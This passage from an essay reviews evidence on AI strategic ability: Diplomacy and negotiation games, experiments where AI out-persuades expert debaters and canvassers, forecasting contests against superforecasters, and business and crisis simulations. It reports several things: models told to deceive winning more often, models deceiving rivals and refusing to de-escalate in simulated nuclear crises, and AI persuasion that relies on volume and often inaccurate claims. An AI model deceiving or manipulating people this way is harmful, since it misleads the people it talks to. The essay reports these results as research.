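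Meta's other program, Diplodocus, plays a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, says that Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland as England, later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position. As Germany, it built fleets where people build armies, which left it open to a French attack that usually didn't come. Zijlstra suspects that he and other experienced players would raise their average results by copying this opening, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. A chief executive who would lose the job after one failure also has reason to avoid a plan that is best on average. Some of the room for AI to outperform human strategists may therefore come from how people feel about losing, and a board that wanted those gains would have to accept the failures as well.

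General-purpose language models have not shown the same superiority in games that depend on deals. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a four-player conquest game with secret objectives, private talks and unenforceable agreements. Forty students and staff from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and won 41.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, a difference that could easily be chance. The best AI in the study therefore only matched educated people who were not expert players. The human players bargained harder than the models, made simpler deals and rarely promised troops to an opponent. Telling a mixed group of AI agents to use deception when necessary raised the group's win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, so part of the models' weakness may have been a habit of being helpful.

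Negotiation can also reduce a stronger player's lead. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), OpenAI's o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points of game score when players could not negotiate. When they could, its lead was 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. This may be because agreements restrict what the stronger side can do. Bismarck's rivals could also make treaties with each other, and an AI in his place that planned better than any of them would have to deal with all of them at once.

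### What leaders can't practise

Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself before it met Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues say their method suits problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a war or a market. A program that practised in a business simulation would learn the simulation's designers' assumptions about how customers and rivals behave, including the wrong ones.

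The rules of a game also stay fixed. A Stratego player can hide a piece but can't invent a new one, persuade the referee to change the scoring or switch to another game. Companies and governments regularly do the equivalent. KataGo lost even though its opponents made only legal moves, and a strategist outside a game also has to expect moves that nobody has listed.

Games also have a clear score, but that alone was not enough to train the Generals.io program from scratch. Players win by capturing the opponent's base, and a beginner moving at random almost never does so. Straka and colleagues therefore started the two bases only two to six squares apart and, as the program learned, increased the distance in five stages until it was normal. Developers could train an AI strategist in a similar way, starting with negotiations that last an hour and moving on to ones that last a week. But Straka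 and colleagues could test at every stage whether the program still won at the greater distance, and nobody could run such a test quickly for a ten-year rivalry.

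## Persuasion experiments with AI and expert humans

Persuasion is much quicker to test than strategy in a ten-year rivalry. The contests with elite debaters and professional fundraisers mentioned earlier come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper's four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners.

In the first three experiments, each listener rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Listeners were randomly assigned to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something unpolitical. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final ratings of listeners who talked to a persuader and those of the control group, adjusted for the first ratings. The researchers did not tell listeners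 whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, were told to rely on information.

The human persuaders were random members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters researched their issues in advance, practised on real listeners and could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The AI systems moved listeners by about 14 points in the first two experiments, more than any group of people did. Debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI did, and canvassers 5.9 points less.

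Individual skill mattered surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between persuaders of the same kind at about 0.7 points, so the AI was more than eight standard deviations above the average debater. The 0.7 is a cautious substitute from the other groups, because the debaters' own results showed no reliable differences between them. This narrow spread may be a sign of a ceiling, but if so, it limited people typing messages and not the AI.

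### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. With it, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. In the same experiment, some listeners talked to an AI that had to imitate the debaters' message length and response time.

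| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

Language models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target length every day. If *E* is the desired average, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of conversations already finished, the next target is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). With a desired average of 51 words, and an average of 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the next target would be 45 words.

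Coaching helped the debaters, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points. That lead disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length. Most of its advantage over the best human persuaders in the study therefore came from speed, which doesn't show that the AI had better judgement about what to say.

The tie also doesn't rule out a more skilled persuader doing better at 55 words a message. The slowed AI still had instructions to rely on information, which suits a persuader who can deliver a lot of it. A model trained to persuade in a few short sentences might do better. The slowed AI also seems to have been slightly more persuasive than uncoached debaters, since it was 4.2 points behind the unrestricted AI and they were 6.0 behind, but those figures come from different experiments.

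An automated system counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't distinguish the remaining gap between AI and people from zero. Persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. It is unclear why more claims help. A longer list is more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular listener, but listeners may also assume that somebody with many arguments has a strong case.

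People's reading speed may be the next limit on AI persuasion. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,800 words in a typical conversation of six messages. Reading that at 240 words a minute takes over seven minutes, about half of a 14-minute conversation. The slowed AI made a third as many claims and was about 4 points less persuasive. If tripling the claims again added another 4 points, the AI would need more than 110 claims. At the same number of words per claim, that is 5,300 words, or 22 minutes of reading. The AI could fit in more claims by using shorter sentences or keeping people talking for longer.

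### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already suggested that AI might beat elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. They had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods that campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction.

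Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was small. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with about 1.6 extra points, and a hundred times as much with 3.2. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had further trained them in different ways.

The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose the most promising. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of the older of the two GPT-4o versions. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, describes persuasion as a natural, profitable use of AI that is easy to train for, and this result supports the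 last point.

Telling the models about the listener made them only about 0.4 points more persuasive. This fits poorly with the common picture of a manipulator who works out each victim's weaknesses. But the models had only some personal details and the listener's own explanation of their view, and a friend or long-serving adviser knows much more.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Nearly 30% of the most persuasive combination's claims would be inaccurate. The most persuasive models tended to be the least accurate, but telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

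Researchers can easily mistake the limit of one method for a general ceiling. The earlier study *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested single written messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Each doubling of a model's size made its messages about 0.9 points more persuasive, so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) helped as much as going from 300 to 600 billion. Most of this gain seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the largest models already did perfectly. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people, and the researchers expected a ceiling soon for messages of this kind. But in the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message from the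 same model.

### What remains months later

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the listeners from the first three experiments for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to about 1.5 points. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

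An AI could talk to the same person repeatedly. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points, that 40% of any effect remains a month later, and that the effects simply add up. The person would eventually be about 17 points from their original view just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. Nobody has tested whether effects accumulate like this, or whether people get tired of the arguments.

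The fading of persuasion matters less when the listener acts at once. Someone who signs a contract after a conversation is still bound by it after their enthusiasm fades. But in politics people often act long after they are persuaded, and the evidence from real campaigns is discouraging. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and visits on whom people vote for in general elections was zero.

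The experiments assigned individual voters at random, so an opponent wouldn't have known whom to contact in reply. The result therefore can't come from rival campaigns persuading people but cancelling each other out. Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most follow their party. Contact months before the election did change opinions, but the change faded before people voted. Campaigns also persuaded voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels don't decide people's votes.

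The AI experiments resemble those votes on single proposals more than a general election. Listeners heard one side of one issue, with no opponent replying and usually no party telling them what to think. If human canvassers have no effect in the last weeks of a presidential race, an AI twice as persuasive may have none either, though Kalla and Broockman say campaigns might still find better messages.

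Some campaigns did find voters they could persuade. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to find which groups responded, then concentrated on those groups. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. An AI that could run thousands of such experiments might gain more by choosing its audience than by arguing better.

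### Opinions and actions

Leaders usually need people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to act. They ran two experiments, each with eight real petitions, on 14,779 British adults. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in the other.

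The AI systems that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could easily have been missed. Still, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A model that could choose freely among emotional appeals, concrete plans, small commitments and other techniques raised them by 23.7.

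Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who had. So the AI was partly getting sympathisers to do what they might have done anyway. This is different from getting opponents to act, but it is still a useful skill for a leader, since many campaigns fail because their supporters stay at home.

In the fourth experiment of the study with debaters and canvassers, eighteen canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked listeners to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per listener and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The AI's lead was 14.7 pence, though Clark, who described the first version of the paper, gives 10.8 pence. When the researchers offered listeners another £1 about four and a half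 months later, they found no remaining effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

We can't assume that speed also explains this lead, because Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down only in an experiment about opinions, and the petition study suggests that giving people more facts does less to make them act than to change their opinions. The people asked to give rated the AI above the canvassers on every question. The largest difference was in helping them make a concrete plan to give, but people who have just been generous may rate their partner highly on everything. The conversations were also in writing, and canvassers may be more persuasive face to face.

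These actions required little effort or sacrifice. Signing took about a minute, and the listeners gave away money they had only just received. In the first petition experiment, people could also earn money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times. Talking to the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition. None of the experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to risk a job, lend their savings or go to war.

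### The dispute over superpersuasion

Writers on AI use "superpersuasion" for persuasive ability well beyond any human's. Barak and Edelman doubt that it is possible, and compare it to persuading a dog to give up its bone or a child to give up a toy. The comparison is partly unfair, because dogs can't follow an argument and most parents eventually get the toy back. But it points to a weakness in the experiments, because few listeners had much to lose by changing their minds about a policy. The closest equivalent to giving up the bone was giving away part of a pound, which is also a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

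In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more generally that people evolved to be careful about what others tell them, since anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. People compare a claim with what they already think and consider whether they can trust the speaker. On this view, propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they are already inclined to believe. The faded opinions, the failed campaigns and the sympathisers who signed petitions all fit Mercier's account.

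Other results fit it less well. In the 2026 study of debaters and canvassers, listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's impression that the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. People may be much better at judging whether a friend or rival is trustworthy than at checking dozens of factual claims from a stranger.

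*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that predictions of an AI apocalypse overrate raw intelligence. Its imagined villain is a brilliant but frail mind that can do nothing without accomplices, so it has to rely on persuasion, bribery and blackmail. People who worry about persuasion can reply that such a villain doesn't need to be much better than a human at each conversation if it can hold millions of them. If one conversation in a hundred changed a vote, ten million conversations would change 100,000 votes, while a canvasser who held 10,000 conversations in a career would change 100.

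The difficulty is getting ten million people to listen. Researchers paid participants in these experiments about £12 an hour to talk. If only one person in a hundred would spend 15 minutes arguing about politics with a machine unpaid, a campaign would have to approach a billion people to reach ten million. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. But millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots, so whoever controls a popular one starts with an audience.

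Averages can also hide the few people who respond very strongly. If one listener in 10,000 were willing to make a serious sacrifice for an AI, the average effect would be too small for any of these experiments to detect, but an AI that held ten million conversations would reach a thousand such people. Cult leaders recruit in much the same way, from far fewer conversations. If those thousand people did what the AI asked, it would matter little whether, as Mercier could argue, they were already looking for somebody to follow.

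Persuading a few powerful people is a different task, and more important for strategy. Bismarck had to keep one king behind his policy for years while rivals with their own access to the king argued against it. The AI systems in these experiments talked to strangers for a few minutes, and nobody argued against them. In Diplomacy, where the listeners were rivals, Cicero's attempts at persuasion succeeded only about half as often as those of human players, though a current model would probably negotiate better. But arguing faster won't necessarily help persuade a minister who has known the other advisers for twenty years and can take a week to decide.

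Rivals may also have the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could still shift, because the company that supplies the AI could decide which positions it will argue for.

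## Forecasting contests and experiments on strategic decisions

A persuasive adviser helps a leader only if the advice is right, which depends largely on what happens next. Forecasting is also the part of strategic judgement that researchers can score most exactly. They mostly use the squared error described earlier, called the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose two of four possible events happen. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who says 80% for the two that happen and 20% for the two that don't scores 0.04. A bolder forecaster who uses 90% and 10% but is on the wrong side once scores 0.21, the average of 0.81 for the miss and 0.01 for each of the other three forecasts.

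"Superforecasters" is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for the people who did consistently best in forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies began to sponsor in 2011. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But in an earlier study of political experts, Tetlock found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. By comparison, nine years passed between Bismarck taking office in 1862 and founding the German empire in 1871.

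### AI against the superforecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no AI can have read the answers. Some questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the best models did about as well as the median of a group from the general public and significantly worse than superforecasters. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models beat the human crowd on 464 questions from the website Metaculus but did worse than the experts. In March 2026, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench's market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against about 0.059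 for the best AI (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

Four months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines the forecasts of several language models. Its *p*-value was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The test found no significant difference, but it doesn't prove that there is none. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

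Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Those superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although trials have shown that teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

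More seriously, a system can score well by copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 human and AI forecasters with the price they saw. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. (Without this adjustment, if all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would seem to beat it at the usual 5% threshold.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, neither the best humans nor the best AI clearly added anything to the price. Strategists usually have no price to copy, because there are no markets on questions such as whether a rival's finance director will accept a merger.

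### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus hides the human forecasts from the bots in its own contests. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of the website's professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that a bot couldn't make the team through luck on those 99. It then combined each side's forecasts into one per question.

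The score depends on the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave that outcome 60% and the bots 50%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.5 / 0.6), or about −18. The last column of the table uses this formula to show what each season's average means. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Bots' equivalent forecast where the Pros say 60% |
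|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The gap in summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). But the best individual humans were still ahead. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08. Most bots use the same few language models, so they probably share many mistakes, which a majority vote can't remove.

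In the same summer, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest with about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants. AIs finished first, second and fifth when it ended on 5 September. In the spring cup, humans had come first and second and an AI third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The human entrants were mostly not Pros, and Hindustan Times notes that they weren't necessarily the world's best.

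Luck also matters a great deal over only fifty questions. In the spring contest, the gap between the Pro and bot teams had an SD of about 18 points across questions, judging by the published margin of error. If the gap between two cup entrants varied as much, luck alone would give the difference in their totals over fifty questions an SD of about 130 points (18 × √50). So the most accurate entrant could easily finish behind several others. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies calls such results "exhibition results" but now considers AI close to human performance, which they denied a year earlier.

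The cup's winner, Jeffrey Liang, built his bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars and beat four companies that together had raised over $15 million. Most of the skill therefore seems to come from language models that anyone can rent, so a government that used them would have to expect its rivals to use them too.

Some developers point to their betting profits instead. One of the people behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A gambler making fair bets would have about a one in 55,000 chance of doing that (35 / 1,940,000), so about 18 in a million would succeed by luck. The profit would therefore prove little if he were just one of Kalshi's many customers. It is better evidence because he belongs to the small group of people who build AI forecasters, but developers who lost $35 wouldn't have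 made the news.

### How much accuracy is left to gain

Whether AI can go far beyond the best forecasters depends on how much of their remaining error is due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that Pros score about 0.13 better than someone who gives every event a 50% chance, which leaves an average error of about 0.12. Even a perfect forecaster would have that much error if every event had a true probability of 14%. But better evidence can make events more predictable, and the score doesn't show how much of the Pros' error such evidence would remove.

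Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there is little accuracy left to gain. Markets in the study predicted sports results and film revenues only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models. Scott Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams equal through measures such as salary caps, and viewers would lose interest if they could foresee the winner. On sport, the markets beat guesses of 50% by only 0.04, less than a third of the Pros' improvement on Metaculus.

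Alexander puts forecasters on a scale where the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He makes several rough guesses at the highest score AI could reach. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would reach 56. If it improved on Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier ones, it would reach 65. He admits that such comparisons aren't convincing, but thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

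In 2016 Travis Martin and colleagues studied the limits of prediction by trying to forecast how widely links would be shared on Twitter. They had unusually good data on the users, the content and earlier successes, yet their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated links spreading through an artificial network and varied how much the forecaster knew. Very accurate predictions were possible only if the forecaster knew the system perfectly and the links were almost equally good. Even a small error in judging a link's quality considerably lowered the limit on accuracy. They expect the limit to be lower in social systems with worse data.

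This is good evidence that some social outcomes are partly unpredictable, but the limit applies to forecasts made before anyone shares the link. Someone who has watched the first hour of sharing knows much more, just as a leader can revise a plan after seeing how rivals respond. The study was also about how far links spread, and runaway popularity may be harder to predict than whether a parliament will pass a budget.

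AI forecasters can probably improve most by reading more. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the writer a week. For one cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, and so far it hasn't clearly beaten the Pros. But it went from far behind them to level with them within about a year, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop exactly at their level.

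Developers can also wipe a bot's memory, which is impossible with a human forecaster. They give the bot only the news from before a past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again. Barak and Edelman's point that nobody can replay history therefore doesn't fully apply to forecasting. It still applies to decisions, since old news shows only what followed from the decision leaders actually made. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, information from after the event often leaks into these replays, so they don't prove that a bot equals the best humans.

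All these contests test only short-term forecasts. Cup questions resolve within four months, and the spring contest's questions all resolved by May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

### Predicting what a decision will cause

Leaders also need to predict what will happen if they choose one course over another. According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" in about 2025, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers whom Alexander consulted in late 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions.

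Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead a leader. Suppose that half of all companies are in trouble. Of the troubled companies, 80% cut their prices and 40% go bankrupt. Of the healthy companies, 20% cut their prices and 10% go bankrupt. Suppose also that price cuts have no effect on bankruptcy. A perfect forecaster who knew only whether a company had cut its prices would give a 34% chance of bankruptcy to one that had and 16% to one that hadn't, because price cuts are a sign of trouble. A chief executive who mistook the difference for the effect of cutting prices would reject a harmless policy.

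*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the essay that introduces a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, ranks strategic questions by how much knowledge of cause and effect they require. The easiest is what will happen if present trends continue. Predicting the effect of a familiar action, such as raising the marketing budget, is harder. Predicting the effect of something the company has never done is harder still, and the company has to judge it from similar cases, as Apple did when it drew on its success with phone chips in deciding to design its own laptop chips. The hardest task is making a plan that needs a new idea of how a business could work, such as Sam Walton's for Walmart. AI has done best on the first kind of question, where there are many past cases to learn from.

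In a study in the issue, Kumar and colleagues used investors' reactions to company takeovers as a test. Machine-learning models trained on many past deals outperformed human decision makers. But a share price reaction reflects only investors' opinion of a deal, and it may take the companies years to learn whether that opinion was right.

### Simulated companies and real ventures

In a 2024 Harvard Business Review article, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described an experiment in which each player ran a car company in a simulation of the American car industry. Players made a series of connected decisions, and a virtual board could dismiss anyone who did badly. The human players were university students and senior staff of a South Asian bank, not car executives. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than the best of them on most measures, including market share and profit. But the board dismissed GPT-4o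 sooner, because the model had fitted its plans closely to normal conditions and coped badly with shocks such as a collapse in demand. The best human players had kept more room to change course.

The AI's weakness could outweigh its higher profits. A company that grows by 10% a year but has a 15% chance of failing each year is worth, on average, about half its starting value after ten years (1.10¹⁰ × 0.85¹⁰). With 6% growth and a 2% chance of failing each year, the average is about one and a half times the starting value.

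GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might handle shocks better, though Allen and McDonald's contribution to the special issue gives some reason to doubt it. They tested successive language models in a business simulation with irreversible decisions and slow, unreliable feedback. The models improved greatly overall, but the most advanced ones had become worse at dealing with uncertainty. The simulation was much simpler than running a company, because it had no real competitors or office politics and the models couldn't act as agents.

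Felipe Csaszar, another contributor to the issue, has argued that researchers should make strategic foresight checkable. He and his co-authors ran a forecasting tournament on 30 technology ventures raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. The models and humans made their predictions before the results existed, so the results couldn't leak. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked nearly four out of five pairs of ventures in the right order, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual amounts raised. The human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

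With only 30 ventures, the uncertainty range around 0.74 is about 0.5 to 0.9, all of it above the best human figure. The humans were several hundred managers recruited online and three investors with MBAs. Successful venture capitalists would have been stronger opponents, and they normally meet the founders before investing. Raising money on Kickstarter also depends mainly on whether a product appeals to the public within a few weeks, and a venture can do well there but fail a year later.

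### Finding similar cases

Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models at finding past cases that resemble a current problem, a task strategists often face. People often missed valid comparisons but rarely chose a false one. The models missed few valid comparisons but added many that only looked relevant.

Suppose that ten of a hundred past cases are similar to the current one. A person might find four of them plus one false match, while a model might find nine plus nine false matches. A person who checked the model's list would consider 18 cases instead of 100, and could end up with more good matches than either found alone. This works only if the person can recognise a false match even when the model explains it well.

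Bad comparisons can be expensive, as de Soto found when he took his experience from Peru to Florida.

Another experiment in the issue, by Kanis and colleagues, tested whether an AI assistant improves people's own strategic judgement. With a language model, participants considered more aspects of a problem but in less depth, and they didn't get better at foreseeing the results of their choices. The extra material may have overloaded them and made the decision feel less like their own. This is a bigger problem for Barak and Edelman's human chief executive with AI advisers, who gains from the advice only by using it well, than for an AI that makes the decision itself.

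### The objection that AI returns average opinion

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, argues that language models can't produce strategic breakthroughs because of how they generate text. A model gives the highest probabilities to wording that resembles what was most common in its training data, and developers usually limit its output to the likeliest continuations. The model is therefore excellent at expressing mainstream opinion on a subject, which covers much strategic work, such as summarising a market or applying a standard framework. But a plan that hardly anyone has thought of has a probability near zero and almost never appears.

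For example, if one strategist in a thousand would propose a certain plan, a model that answered in the same proportions would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once in a thousand attempts. A model that ignored unlikely answers might never produce it. Even if the first model did, somebody would have to recognise the one good plan among a thousand.

The argument is strongest for a model that has only learned to predict text. Further training on results can make an unusual answer more likely if it succeeds, as it did for AlphaGo's strange 37th move. Telling the Future also describes how, after language models solved important open problems in mathematics, its writer gave up the view that they couldn't produce ideas close to the frontier of human knowledge. However, a proof is much easier to check than a business plan.

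Being close to the centre is an advantage in forecasting, where the median of a group usually beats most of its members. In business it can be a disadvantage, because a company gains little from a good plan that all its competitors also follow. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that a new market will be worth $100 million, and entering it costs $20 million. A company that enters alone makes $80 million. If ten companies follow the model's advice to enter and split the market equally, each loses $10 million.

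In the special issue, Neshenko and Ryall present a theoretical model of competition between AI systems that learn from feedback over a limited period. Innovation can speed up at first, but the systems may then settle into self-reinforcing patterns, and innovation stops until humans introduce new ideas. This conclusion assumes that AI systems can't come up with such ideas, a point on which McBride and his critics disagree.

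### Simulated crises

In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on what to do but differed considerably in particular actions. The experts were much closer to real decision makers than students are, but a war game has no correct answer, so the study couldn't show whose decisions were better.

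In 2026, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, with no human players. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. They were also willing to use nuclear weapons, and none ever chose to give way, even under severe pressure. Their reasoning about opponents suggests considerable strategic ability, but their refusal to back down would be dangerous in a leader whose opponent also refused. In the negotiation game described earlier, in which players had secret objectives, the best model did only about as well as students and university staff.

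Simulations like these are weak evidence on whether a government should let an AI decide. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that organisations will first give AI control where they can measure its performance, whether or not those tasks require the deepest reasoning. Investment firms quickly handed trading decisions to algorithms once they could see that the algorithms did better. The essay lists four conditions for letting an AI decide: frequent results, limited losses, a clear objective, and someone who is responsible if things go wrong. Daily changes to a shop's prices can meet all four. In a nuclear crisis, the losses have no limit, and no government has enough results to learn from.

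## AI systems running businesses, and the gains from speed and copies

A small shop meets all four conditions. Sales come in every day, the owner can lose no more than the budget, the objective is profit, and the owner answers for mistakes. Running a shop also requires an AI agent to combine tasks that the experiments tested separately, such as predicting demand and dealing with people.

### Vending machines and shops

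*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine, $500 and a small daily fee to pay. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for a person who tried once. But every model had some runs that collapsed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't get its goods into the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and then protested about "unauthorized fees" when the daily charge continued. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and when the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up.

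*AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of vending machines in which each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a simple stock-control rule. When demand is steady, such a rule can leave almost no room for improvement. If a machine sells an average of 10 cans a day, with a standard deviation (SD) of 4, and a visit takes four days to arrange, it will sell 40 cans on average in that time, with an SD of 8 (4 × √4). A manager who orders a visit when 53 cans are left therefore has only about a 5% chance of running out.

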